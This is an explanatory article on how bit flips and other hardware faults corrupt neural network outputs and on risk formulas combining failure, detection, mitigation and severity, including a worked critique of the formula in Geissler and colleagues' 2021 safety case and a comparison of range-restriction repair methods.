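# Risk-weighted safety metrics for neural network faults: failure probability, detection, mitigation and severity

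## What is a neural network fault, and why is an error rate not enough to judge its danger?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian", by multiplying and adding many numbers. These numbers include the weights, which are set during training and stored in memory. A neural network fault is a physical defect or disturbance in the hardware that holds or processes these numbers. The standard example is a bit flip, in which one binary digit in memory changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most flips have no effect, some stop the program, and a few make the network give a wrong answer without any sign of trouble.

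Engineers who build neural networks into cars or robots want to know how much harm faults in those networks will cause. An error rate gives them only part of the answer, because the harm also depends on whether the system detects the error, whether it can correct it, and how serious the consequences are. Risk-weighted safety metrics combine the error rate and these other factors into one figure.

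### From a flipped bit to a wrong label

Most computers use DRAM as their main memory. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with a charged cell representing 1 and an empty one 0. *Special Session* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this charge leaks away through the cell's transistor, so the memory must refresh its cells continually, usually every 64 milliseconds. If a cell loses its charge too early, a stored 1 turns into a 0. Radiation, such as neutrons from cosmic rays or alpha particles from radioactive isotopes, can also flip bits. Engineers call such a change in stored data a soft error if the hardware stays intact.

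In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) give an example of what can happen next. They replaced one weight in the first layer of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a very large value. That layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image to find patterns such as edges. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so one bad weight distorts the filter's whole output. The next layers multiply and add these distorted values, which typically makes them grow further. The network then computes a score for each digit and picks the highest. In the example, the scores were wrong, and the network labelled an image of a "0" as a "7".

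### Why the position of the bit matters

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a format known as FP32. It works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 bits hold the mantissa, which sets the digits. With s for the sign bit, e for the stored exponent and m for the mantissa, the value is, as *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) writes it:

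(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/2²³)

Take the weight 0.15625, which equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. Its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Single flips change it as follows.

| Bit that flips | Stored exponent afterwards | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 0.15625 |
| Sign bit | 124 | −0.15625 |
| Top exponent bit (worth 128) | 252 | about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| Second exponent bit (worth 64) | 60 | about 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
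| Lowest exponent bit (worth 1) | 125 | 0.3125 |
| Top mantissa bit | 124 | 0.21875 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 124 | about 0.156250015 |

Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The worst mantissa flip raises it by 40%, and the mildest changes it in the eighth decimal place. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the general result that mantissa errors stay bounded, while exponent errors multiply or divide the value by powers of two that grow very fast from one bit to the next.

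Trained networks are vulnerable to flips in the top exponent bit because their weights cluster closely around zero. Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that bit, so flipping it always makes the weight larger. The next few exponent bits are almost always 1, and flipping one shrinks the weight to nearly nothing, which usually does little harm in a network with millions of weights. Geissler and colleagues traced nearly all the wrong labels from single flips in weights to the top exponent bit, and none to the mantissa. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) counted only flips in sign and exponent bits, and found that the top exponent bit accounted for about 93% and 91% of those that caused an accuracy loss of more than 10% in two small networks.

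The effect of a fault depends partly on the number format. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) measured what electromagnetic pulses do to weights in embedded devices. The range of the FP32 weights grew by a factor of about 10³⁹ on average. Weights in 8-bit or 4-bit integer formats cannot grow like this because the format caps their size. Kundu and colleagues, working with 8-bit weights, had to flip 250 sign bits in every layer of a digit-recognition network before its accuracy fell by one or two percent.

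### How long a fault lasts and where it strikes

A transient fault, such as a soft error, happens once and leaves no damage. A permanent fault comes from a defect in the chip, such as a wire that always reads 0. An intermittent fault also comes from a lasting defect, but it corrupts results only occasionally. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe such a case at the Chinese company ByteDance. They ran the same small training program 50 times under identical settings on a graphics processor (GPU) that had already produced wrong results, and only one run went wrong. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, took the workloads that had triggered errors and replayed them on other defective GPUs from ByteDance. The worst GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, while those that failed least often did so in about one replay in a hundred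 million.

Fault terminology varies across the industry. Meta (2025), describing its own data centres, classifies as "transient" those faults that appear only under load, such as those caused by overheating.

Faults also differ in which values they change. A weight fault changes a stored weight. Since a program usually loads its weights only once, the fault affects every input until the weights are reloaded. A neuron fault changes an intermediate value that the network computes for one input and overwrites on the next. A single flip may therefore affect one image or thousands, so an error rate per flip means something different from an error rate per image. To reflect this, Geissler and colleagues kept each weight fault in place for 1,000 images in their tests but drew a new neuron fault for every image.

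### The four outcomes of a fault

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults by their outcomes, using a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware.

A **benign** fault leaves the output unchanged. This can happen because the bit flip barely changed a value, or because the corrupted weight didn't contribute to the output. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes weights that the network multiplies by zero, so the product is still zero whatever finite value the flip produces. The large majority of faults are benign. When Geissler and colleagues flipped one random bit per image in three image classifiers, between 1.3% and 2.4% of the flips led to a wrong label, and fewer than 1% led to an error that was immediately apparent.

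The hardware can also find and repair the damage, in which case the fault is **corrected**. Error-correcting memory (ECC) does this with extra check bits. According to the AI company Adept, the usual variant can repair one flipped bit in a stored value but can only detect two. When two bits flip, the hardware raises an alarm and the program stops.

That stop is a **detected uncorrectable error (DUE)**, meaning that the system detects a problem but cannot repair it on the spot. Geissler and colleagues assume that a DUE reduces availability but not safety, because a second classifier can take over or the vehicle can make an emergency stop. The assumption is reasonable where a backup exists or stopping is safe, and a designer has to show that for each use.

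**Silent data corruption (SDC)** is the remaining case, in which the output is wrong and there is no error signal. Dimitris Gizopoulos, a professor of computer architecture, describes the ideal on the blog Computer Architecture Today as a machine whose results are either correct or known to be wrong, an ideal that SDC violates.

Whether an error is a DUE or an SDC depends on which alarms count as detection. A flip can produce an infinity or a "not a number" (NaN), the code a computer stores when a calculation has no numerical result. Geissler and colleagues count these as DUEs because software can easily check for them, but Tung and colleagues count them as SDCs because the hardware doesn't report them. In the latter's simulations of permanent defects in a GPU, the choice would hardly matter, because infinities and NaNs made up only 1.01% of about 600 million corrupted values, while about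 half were zeros. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit, so the textbook example of a single flipped bit describes memory upsets better than defective chips. Lei and colleagues examined a faulty GPU that should have computed −8.58 × 10²⁰ but sometimes returned a value near zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign, and sometimes infinity. Of these errors, a check for infinities and NaNs would have caught only the infinity.

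### Mistakes of a healthy network

A network also makes mistakes on perfect hardware. Before Kundu and colleagues injected any faults, their digit-recognition network correctly classified 97.28% of images, and a network of the same shape correctly classified 88.17% of images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The remaining errors come from what the networks learned. A network given the same image on another healthy machine makes the same mistake, so error-correcting memory and repeated calculation do not help.

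Geissler and colleagues count a wrong label as SDC only if the fault-free network labels that image correctly. Their SDC rate therefore measures the errors that faults cause and excludes those the network makes without a fault.

### Fault, failure and harm

An aviation accident that involved no neural network illustrates the steps between a flipped bit and an injury. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. Airbus found that a recent software release had left a flight-control computer vulnerable to bit flips from high-energy particles. *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, identifies a cosmic ray as the most plausible trigger, though the official US investigation was still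 open in May 2026.

If that explanation is right, the fault was the flipped bit, the failure was the movement of the elevator (the control surface that tilts the nose up or down) without a pilot's command, and the harm was the injuries. Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft, and its remedy for the affected computers was to restore the previous software version. Software can change the effect of a particle hit, though not how often hits occur. Daniels, a software safety engineer, suspects that bits flip quite often at cruising altitude and that most aircraft systems cope because several channels perform the same calculation and outvote the one that went wrong.

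Published rates are hard to compare because they count different steps between a fault and the harm it causes, and none of the rates here measures the harm itself. Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with an earlier rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Gizopoulos warns that "one in a thousand" is the share of chips with a defect, and that nobody knows how many wrong results those chips produce per day. Lei and colleagues come closer to counting failures. They report 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or roughly one per two million hours, but this includes only the incidents their monitor caught.

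### What a safety case is

In aviation, rail and other regulated industries, developers often have to convince a regulator that a system is safe before it can go into service. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The environment matters because a car that is safe on a road may be unsafe on rough ground.

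Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Its **goals** are the claims to be established, with broad claims at the top and narrower ones below. The **context** is the set of conditions under which the claims hold, and the **evidence** is the tests and analyses that support them. Geissler and colleagues built a prototype of this kind for image classifiers that use range restriction, a safeguard that compares a network's intermediate values with bounds recorded beforehand and replaces any that fall outside them. One goal is that the safeguard detects harmful faults, and the evidence is a series of experiments that deliberately flip bits. The context includes the number format and the data used to set the bounds. Different data would give different bounds, so someone would have to check the argument again.

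### Four factors instead of one

Suppose a car's glovebox lamp and one of its brake lamps each burn out about once in ten years, so their error rates are equal. The driver notices the failed glovebox lamp on opening the glovebox but cannot see the brake lamp from the seat. The car's other brake lamps partly compensate for the failed one. At worst, the glovebox fault makes the driver search for gloves in the dark, while the brake lamp fault leads to a collision from behind.

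The comparison uses four quantities, which Geissler and colleagues combine in a formula taken from the safety analysis of self-driving tests. **Failure probability** is the chance that a given type of failure occurs per unit of use, such as an hour or an image. **Detection probability** is the share of harmful faults that a monitor flags. **Mitigation probability** is the chance that the system makes the failure harmless. **Severity** is how serious the resulting harm is if the system does not.

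In a traffic camera, two bit flips may be equally likely to occur and equally likely to go undetected. One makes the network label a pedestrian as empty background, and a car that relies on the camera may drive on. The other makes it label a parked car as a pedestrian, and the approaching car slows down for no reason. Geissler and colleagues assign the first error a severity of about one and the second about zero.

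Failure probability and mitigation probability are easy to misread. A failure probability may count raw bit flips or wrong outputs. At the rates measured above, 1.3% to 2.4% of bit flips lead to wrong outputs, so the first number is about 40 to 80 times the second. A mitigation probability may cover detected failures or all failures. If a monitor detects half of all failures and the repair works in 90% of those, the mitigation probability is 90% given detection but 45% over all failures.

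## What does the risk formula say, and is it correct?

Geissler and colleagues calculate the risk from hardware faults in two steps. For each fault type i, such as a flipped bit in a weight, they first work out the probability of loss, which is the chance that a failure occurs and the safeguards do not stop it:

P_loss(i) = P_failure(i) × [(1 − P_detection(i)) + (1 − P_mitigation(i))]

They then multiply each result by its severity and add up all the fault types:

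Risk = Σᵢ P_loss(i) × Severity(i)

Suppose a camera system fails once in 10,000 hours, its monitor detects 99% of failures, and the repair works in 98% of cases. The bracket is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so a failure goes undetected or unrepaired about three times in a million hours. If such a failure has a severity of 1, the risk is 0.000003 per hour. A milder type of failure, ten times as frequent but with a severity of 0.01, would add 0.0000003.

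The formula is almost exact when detection and mitigation both work well. When they work poorly, it overstates the risk and can give a probability above 1. Users introduce larger errors when they put in numbers that measure different things.

### Where the formula comes from

Geissler and colleagues cite Koopman and Osyk (2019) for the aim of minimising overall risk. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what a safety case for testing self-driving cars should contain. A human supervisor sits in the car during these tests and takes over when the automation fails. The developer has to show that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and then handles the failure adequately. These requirements correspond to detecting and mitigating faults in a neural network.

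Koopman and Osyk treat the car and the supervisor as one system. The system's failure rate includes the automation's failure rate multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the supervisor mishandles. If the automation fails every 1,000 miles and the supervisor mishandles one failure in 50, this product is one failure per 50,000 miles. A failure counts as mishandled whether the supervisor overlooked the problem or noticed it and steered the wrong way.

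Geissler and colleagues give a version of the formula with separate terms for detection and mitigation, which lets an engineer see whether to improve the monitor or the repair. But the two terms must be compatible, and that depends on what each one counts.

### Following a failure through the system

Suppose a system can repair only the failures its monitor detects. If the monitor detects 400 of 1,000 failures and the repair works on half of those, 200 failures become harmless and 800 do not.

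A failure in this system is harmless only if the monitor detects it and the repair then works. The exact formula is therefore:

P_loss = P_failure × (1 − P_detection × P_mitigation)

Here P_mitigation is the share of detected failures that the repair makes harmless. Splitting the bracket into missed failures and failed repairs gives:

1 − P_detection × P_mitigation = (1 − P_detection) + P_detection × (1 − P_mitigation)

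The printed formula lacks the factor P_detection in front of the last bracket. It therefore applies the 50% repair failure rate to all 1,000 failures, although only the 400 detected failures reached repair. This gives 500 failed repairs, which together with the 600 missed failures makes 1,100 losses from 1,000 failures.

The excess is always P_failure × (1 − P_detection) × (1 − P_mitigation). The following table shows its size for a single failure (P_failure = 1).

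| Detection | Mitigation, given detection | Printed formula | Exact formula | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.0298 | 0.0002 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The printed result exceeds 1 whenever detection and mitigation add up to less than 1. It is never more than twice the exact result, because the sum of the two bracket terms is at most twice the larger term, and the exact result is at least as large as that term.

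An overestimate does no harm if the aim is to show that the risk is below a limit, but it can mislead an engineer choosing between designs. Suppose one design detects half of all failures and repairs all of those, while a second detects 72% and repairs 72% of those. The printed formula gives losses of 0.50 and 0.56, so the first design looks safer. The exact losses are 0.50 and 0.48, so the second is slightly safer.

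The printed formula also overstates the benefit of better mitigation when the monitor misses many failures. In the last row of the table, raising mitigation from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the printed result by 0.1. The true reduction is only 0.04, because mitigation applies just to the 40% of failures that the monitor detects.

### What counts as mitigated

The printed formula also gives different answers depending on whether the mitigation figure covers detected failures or all failures. In the earlier example, with 50% detection and a repair that works on 90% of detected failures, the monitor misses 500 out of 1,000 failures and the repair fails on another 50, so the true loss is 0.55 under either definition.

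| What the mitigation figure counts | Mitigation | Printed formula | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired failures as a share of detected failures | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Repaired failures as a share of all failures | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

The sum would be exact if its mitigation term counted only the failures that the monitor detected but the repair did not fix. These are 5% of all failures, so the sum would be 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55.

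With both figures taken over all failures, the printed formula is an example of the union bound, a basic rule of probability. The chance that at least one of two things happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both happen:

P(missed or unrepaired) = P(missed) + P(unrepaired) − P(missed and unrepaired)

Leaving out the subtraction can only make the result larger, so the sum is a safe overestimate for any system in which a failure that is both detected and mitigated does no harm. This holds no matter how detection and mitigation depend on each other, for instance if the faults that are hardest to detect are also the hardest to repair.

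If harm follows whenever either safeguard fails, the loss also cannot be smaller than the larger of the two terms. If the monitor misses 1% of failures and 2% remain unmitigated, the true loss is between 2% and 3%. If 60% are missed and 50% remain unmitigated, it is between 60% and 100%.

If repair depends on detection, every missed failure also goes unrepaired. When P_mitigation is measured over all failures, 1 − P_mitigation therefore already includes the failures the monitor missed, and adding them again counts them twice. The exact loss is P_failure × (1 − P_mitigation), which is the product Koopman and Osyk describe.

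This problem arises when Geissler and colleagues link their measurements to the formula. They switch on range restriction, inject faults and treat the share of images that still get a wrong label as 1 − P_mitigation. That share covers all the injected faults, including those that never triggered the range check. Adding 1 − P_detection therefore counts the missed faults twice. The error overstates the risk, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion that the safeguard works.

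A mix-up over detection could have the opposite effect and make the risk look far too small. The paper associates P_detection with the share of alarms that accompany a real error, but the formula needs the share of harmful faults that set off an alarm. If a monitor raises one correct alarm and misses 99 harmful faults, all of its alarms are correct, but it catches only 1% of the faults, so P_detection should be 1% rather than 100%. In the paper's tests with weight faults, the choice makes little difference because both shares are about 99% or higher.

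Other safeguards work without detecting anything. For example, a system may run three copies of a calculation and use the majority result, which removes a single wrong answer. Suppose this vote fails to stop 2% of failures, and a separate monitor that triggers an emergency stop misses 1%. Harm then occurs only if both safeguards fail. If they fail independently, the loss is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the printed result of 0.03 is 150 times too high. If the same faults tend to defeat both, the loss could reach 0.01.

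None of these versions includes harm from false alarms. A car that makes an emergency stop on a motorway for no reason is dangerous even if its hardware is working. Geissler and colleagues checked that their range limits raised no alarms during tests without faults, so they could leave this harm out. A designer whose monitor does raise false alarms has to add them as a separate type of failure.

### Most faults do nothing

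Geissler and colleagues define P_failure as the probability that a soft error occurs, whether or not it affects the output. Most soft errors are benign because their effect disappears somewhere in the calculation, which engineers call masking. The printed formula has no separate factor for masking.

In their figures for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, about 18,000 out of a million random bit flips in the weights would cause a wrong label. The range check catches 99.7% of these and misses about 54. Multiplying the million raw flips by the 0.3% miss rate would give 3,000 missed errors, about 56 times the correct number.

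Measuring detection over all flips doesn't solve the problem. Only 1.9% of the flips push a value out of range, so the other 98.1% count as missed. The printed formula then gives a loss of at least 0.981 per flip, although nearly all of these undetected flips are harmless. The union bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful.

Chip designers account for masking with the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF). *Dependability Analysis of Data Storage Systems in Presence of Soft Errors* (2021) defines it as the fraction of faults that become errors, with separate fractions for silent errors (SDC) and detected ones (DUE). *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022) uses these fractions to calculate the failure rate of a memory cell:

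SDC rate = raw fault rate × timing factor × AVF for SDC

The timing factor is the share of time when a flip in the cell can affect the result. All the rates are in FIT (failures per billion hours). The same formula with the AVF for DUE gives the rate of detected errors.

This scheme accounts for safeguards by changing the AVF rather than by adding separate factors. Parity uses an extra bit to reveal a single flip but cannot correct it, so the AVF for SDC becomes zero and the errors count as DUE instead. Error correction sets the AVF for DUE to zero as well. Both zeros apply only to single flips, since two flips in the same stored value leave its parity unchanged.

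Masking can be added to the exact formula in the same way:

P_loss = P_fault × P_harmful × (1 − P_detection × P_mitigation)

P_fault counts raw faults, and P_harmful is the share of them that would cause a wrong output without safeguards. Detection refers only to harmful faults, and mitigation only to those the monitor detects.

A simpler method is to inject faults with the safeguards switched on and measure what share still cause a wrong output. Multiplying this share by the raw fault rate gives the loss directly, because the measurement already includes masking, detection and mitigation. However, readers cannot tell from a single number which of the three needs improvement.

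The amount of masking is hard to guess from a chip's layout. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of more than two million faults for each of three networks on a small commercial chip. Two of the chip's blocks have almost the same area but differ drastically in how often a fault causes a wrong output. The block that controls the order in which the chip processes data is the most vulnerable on the chip. The other applies simple functions to finished results, and later steps often mask a flip there. The chip rarely uses the block that moves data to and from external memory, so that block is about as vulnerable as the one that decodes weights, despite being twice as large.

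Masking also depends on what counts as a wrong output. Tyagi and colleagues count an image classifier's output as wrong if the top label changes, and a speech recognition model's output as wrong if the word error rate changes. They consider the definition an open question for large language models. A fault that replaces one word with a synonym could count as masked under one definition and as silent corruption under another.

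### Adding up fault types

Hardware engineers use similar sums to combine the failure rates of a chip's parts. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (Shah, Xue and colleagues, 2021) gives one for chips that plan a robot's movements. For each component, the formula multiplies the amount of memory by the raw fault rate per megabit and by the probability that a fault affects the output. A component with 2 megabits, 100 FIT per megabit and a 5% chance of affecting the output would contribute 10 FIT.

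Tyagi and colleagues derive a sum of this kind from first principles. They start with three fault sites, each of which is one bit in one clock cycle. Every site either flips or does not, so there are eight possible combinations. The exact probability of a wrong output adds up all eight, each multiplied by the chance that it corrupts the result. The combination without any flips contributes nothing. Those with several flips are so unlikely that the researchers drop them, which leaves:

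P(wrong output) ≈ P₁ × SDC₁ + P₂ × SDC₂ + P₃ × SDC₃

P₁ is the chance of a flip at site 1, and SDC₁ is the chance that this flip causes a wrong output. Tyagi and colleagues put the chance of a flip at about 10⁻¹⁸, so the chance of two independent flips is about 10⁻³⁶. A real chip has many more than three sites, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of sites. Ignoring pairs is safe as long as the number of sites times the chance of a flip is far below 1. For a billion sites, this product is about 10⁻⁹.

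A failure probability such as 10⁻¹⁸ needs a unit. The paper's fault rate for one chip generation, 50 FIT per megabyte, is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ per bit per second. At a clock speed of one gigahertz, the rate per clock cycle is a billion times smaller, so the paper's approximation is even safer than stated.

Ignoring pairs of flips also requires flips to be independent. A single particle can upset neighbouring bits, which makes the probability of a double flip far higher than 10⁻³⁶. Double flips can also have effects that neither flip has alone. For example, according to Geissler and colleagues, a weight smaller than 1 needs at least two flipped exponent bits to turn directly into a "not a number". An engineer can treat multi-bit upsets as a separate fault type with its own probabilities and severity.

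Adding up the error rates for single faults doesn't work when many faults occur at once. When Geissler and colleagues flipped only sign and exponent bits, error rates rose about fourfold, to roughly 7% for one flip in the weights of ResNet-50. Adding the rates for ten such flips gives 72%, and for fourteen it gives more than 100%. If the flips acted independently, ten would corrupt about 53% of images. The measured rate for ten flips was at least 50% in all three networks they tested.

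The risk sum does not require fault types to be fully independent. It is an expected value, the average harm per hour or per image, and averages add up even if one type of fault makes another more likely. But each loss must be counted under only one type. An engineer who lists "weight faults" and "flips in the top exponent bit" as separate types counts some losses twice. Two losses together must also be as bad as the sum of each alone.

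All fault types also need the same unit of exposure. At the rates measured for ResNet-50, a flipped weight that stays in memory for 1,000 images causes about 18 wrong labels on average, while a flipped neuron value, which affects only one image, causes about 0.013. Adding the two per-image error rates without accounting for how long each fault lasts would treat the faults as almost equally harmful.

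Finally, each type needs a single severity, even though its effects may vary widely. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) studied networks that locate objects in images. A single bit flip could add more than 100 false objects to an image or remove about 90% of the correctly detected ones. The severity in the formula therefore has to be an average over the failures that get past the safeguards. If the monitor mostly catches mild failures, an average over all failures would be too low.

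Multiplying probability by severity also hides the difference between rare, severe failures and frequent, minor ones. A failure that occurs once in a million hours with a severity of 1,000 has the same risk as one that occurs once in a thousand hours with a severity of 1. Qutub and colleagues distinguish such cases by reporting separately how often faults silently change the detected objects and how many objects they affect.

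## What did the 2021 study of image classifiers find?

Geissler and colleagues at Intel and the University of British Columbia measured three of the formula's four factors on image classifiers with range restriction. The range check detected about 99% or more of the faults that would have caused a wrong label. The best repair methods left wrong labels in about 1% of images or fewer, even after ten bit flips at once, and the remaining errors were no more dangerous on average than before.

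The researchers did not measure the fourth factor, failure probability, which they took to be a constant of the hardware. They also left detected uncorrectable errors (DUEs) out of the risk, though their own figures show this omission can matter.

### How the experiments worked

The team tested three well-known classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. ResNet-50 has the most layers of the three. The test set was 1,000 photographs from 20 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. All numbers were in FP32 format.

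To set the bounds for range restriction, the researchers first ran 143,000 training images through the fault-free networks. They recorded the smallest and largest values at selected points, such as after each pooling layer, which shrinks an image by summarising neighbouring values. The smallest value was always zero. The largest ranged from 1 to 45 across the layers of ResNet-50, from 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and from 65 to 170 in AlexNet. A flip in the top exponent bit can produce values around 10³⁸, so even a bound of 360 is low enough to detect it.

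To measure detection, the researchers turned the repairs off and flipped one random bit per image, chosen from all 32 bits of a number. They recorded whether any value crossed a bound and whether the label changed. To measure mitigation, they turned the repairs on and flipped one or ten bits per image, chosen only from the sign bit and the eight exponent bits. Leaving out the 23 harmless mantissa bits saved computing time, but it made the test harsher than flipping random bits from all 32. It also accounts for the fourfold rise in error rates. If flips in those 23 bits do nothing, the rates should rise by a factor of 32/9, or about 3.6.

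### How many harmful faults the range check caught

The table shows results for one random flip per image. Precision is the share of alarms that come with a wrong label, excluding cases with infinities or NaNs. Recall is the share of wrong labels that come with an alarm.

| Network and fault | SDC rate | Precision | Recall | Share of SDC from the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weights | 0.018 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
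| ResNet-50, neurons | 0.013 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| VGG-16, weights | 0.024 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| VGG-16, neurons | 0.016 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.397 |
| AlexNet, weights | 0.022 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| AlexNet, neurons | 0.013 | 0.913 | 0.994 | 0.245 |

The SDC rate of 0.018 is low partly because only one random flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit. A flip in that bit changed the label about 57% of the time in ResNet-50, 70% in AlexNet and 77% in VGG-16.

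Neuron faults follow a different pattern because intermediate values vary more than weights. Many are larger than 2, so their top exponent bit is already 1 and flipping it makes them smaller. For these values, the dangerous flips are in other exponent bits. For example, the value 100 has the stored exponent 133, or 10000101 in binary. Flipping the second bit from the left multiplies the value by 2⁶⁴, to about 1.8 × 10²¹. Flips in the lower exponent bits can push a value just past its bound without changing the final label, which explains the lower precision for VGG-16 and AlexNet.

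The paper uses precision for P_detection, where the formula needs recall, but the difference matters much only for neuron faults. In VGG-16, entering the precision of 0.82 instead of the recall of 1.0 would suggest that the monitor misses 18% of harmful faults, when it missed none in the tests. If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, the low precision would make nearly one in five stops after such a fault unnecessary. In the study, an alarm only triggers a repair, and an unnecessary repair is usually harmless.

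A range check cannot detect errors that stay within the bounds, such as camera noise that shifts many values slightly. To catch such errors, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that checks the whole distribution of values in a layer, described in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*. It adds up the output of each filter, sorts the sums and records the smallest, the largest and nine evenly spaced points between them as markers. A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no rules, then compares these markers with those of healthy runs. On five networks, most of them object detectors, the monitor reached at least about 96% precision and 98% recall for memory faults, noise, blur and poor contrast combined. Two to four markers from two or three layers were enough to keep at least 95% of that performance.

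### Five ways to repair a value

The 2021 study compared five methods for replacing out-of-range values, two from earlier work and three new ones.

**Ranger** replaces any value above an upper bound with that bound, and any value below a lower bound with that bound. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021) introduced it in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, and Intel has since built it into OpenVINO, its software for running neural networks.

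**Clipper** replaces any out-of-range value with zero.

**Backflip** uses a faulty value's size to estimate which bit flipped. A flip from 0 to 1 in the second exponent bit multiplies a number by 2⁶⁴, so it can raise a correct value to at most 2⁶⁴ times the upper bound. Any larger value must come from a flip in the top exponent bit. That bit is 0 only in numbers below 2, so the original was small, and Backflip replaces the faulty value with zero. A value between twice the bound and 2⁶⁴ times the bound could have several causes, and Backflip replaces it with 2. A value up to twice the bound was probably large before the flip, so Backflip replaces it with the bound.

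The table traces three corrupted values through these methods in a layer with bounds of 0 and 10.

| Healthy value | Bit that flips | Corrupted value | Ranger | Clipper | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Exponent bit worth 8 | 768 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | Lowest exponent bit | 16 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, Ranger leaves an error of 9.5, while Clipper and Backflip each leave 0.5. Ranger's error is smaller than Clipper's only in the last row, where the healthy value was near the bound.

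Backflip's reasoning fits neuron faults, where the bit flip changes the value itself. After a weight fault, the value is a sum of products, one of which contains the faulty weight. Geissler and colleagues argue that the method still gives a reasonable replacement if that weight's input is close to 1.

The other two methods use the feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces as it slides over the image. **FmapRescale** shrinks out-of-range values in proportion, which keeps some of the differences between them. Suppose a feature map contains the values 0, 4, 20 and 100, and the bounds are again 0 and 10. The method turns 100 into 10 and 20 into 2, but leaves 4 unchanged, so the 20 ends up smaller than the 4. If only one value in the map is too large, the method sets it to the upper bound, as Ranger does.

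**FmapAvg** averages the layer's healthy feature maps, those without out-of-range values, and copies the average into the damaged positions in the other maps. If two healthy maps contain 0.4 and 0.8 at the damaged position, the replacement is 0.6. This works to the extent that different filters in the layer respond to similar features. If no healthy map is left, the method fills in zeros.

### How well the repairs worked

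Without protection, ten flips per image in the weights corrupted at least 50% of the labels, and ten in the neurons corrupted at least 32%. Clipper and Backflip reduced both figures to about 1% or less.

| Method | Weight faults | Neuron faults |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | SDC of about 0.01 or less | SDC below 0.005 |
| Backflip | SDC of about 0.01 or less | SDC below 0.005 |
| FmapAvg | SDC of about 0.01 or less | Weaker with ten faults |
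| FmapRescale | Better than Ranger only | Weaker than Ranger |
| Ranger | Weakest, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet | Very effective except in AlexNet |

For Clipper and Backflip, this is a reduction of more than 50 times for weight faults and more than 38 times for neuron faults.

Ranger probably does worse on weight faults because one bad weight can push an entire feature map out of range. Ranger then fills the map with the upper bound, which affects later layers as if the filter's pattern matched extremely strongly everywhere in the image. Filling the map with zeros amounts to deleting the filter, which networks usually tolerate well. Engineers often prune filters on purpose to make a network smaller. A neuron fault initially damages only one value, so the choice of replacement matters less.

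The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Ranger uses one built-in operation in PyTorch, the software the team used, while Clipper uses three. The researchers expect FmapRescale to need the most computation, followed by FmapAvg and Backflip. They give no timings because these would depend on how well PyTorch supports each operation. On these results, Clipper is the obvious choice for an image classifier because it protects as well as Backflip and is simpler.

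### How dangerous the remaining errors were

To estimate severity, the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on MIOVision, a traffic-camera image dataset with 11 classes. They tested it on 100 images from each class, all of which the network classified correctly without faults. They grouped the classes into three clusters: vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, other road users such as cars, and background. They treated an error as critical, with a severity of about 1, if the predicted class belonged to a less vulnerable cluster than the true class. They gave all other errors a severity of about 0.

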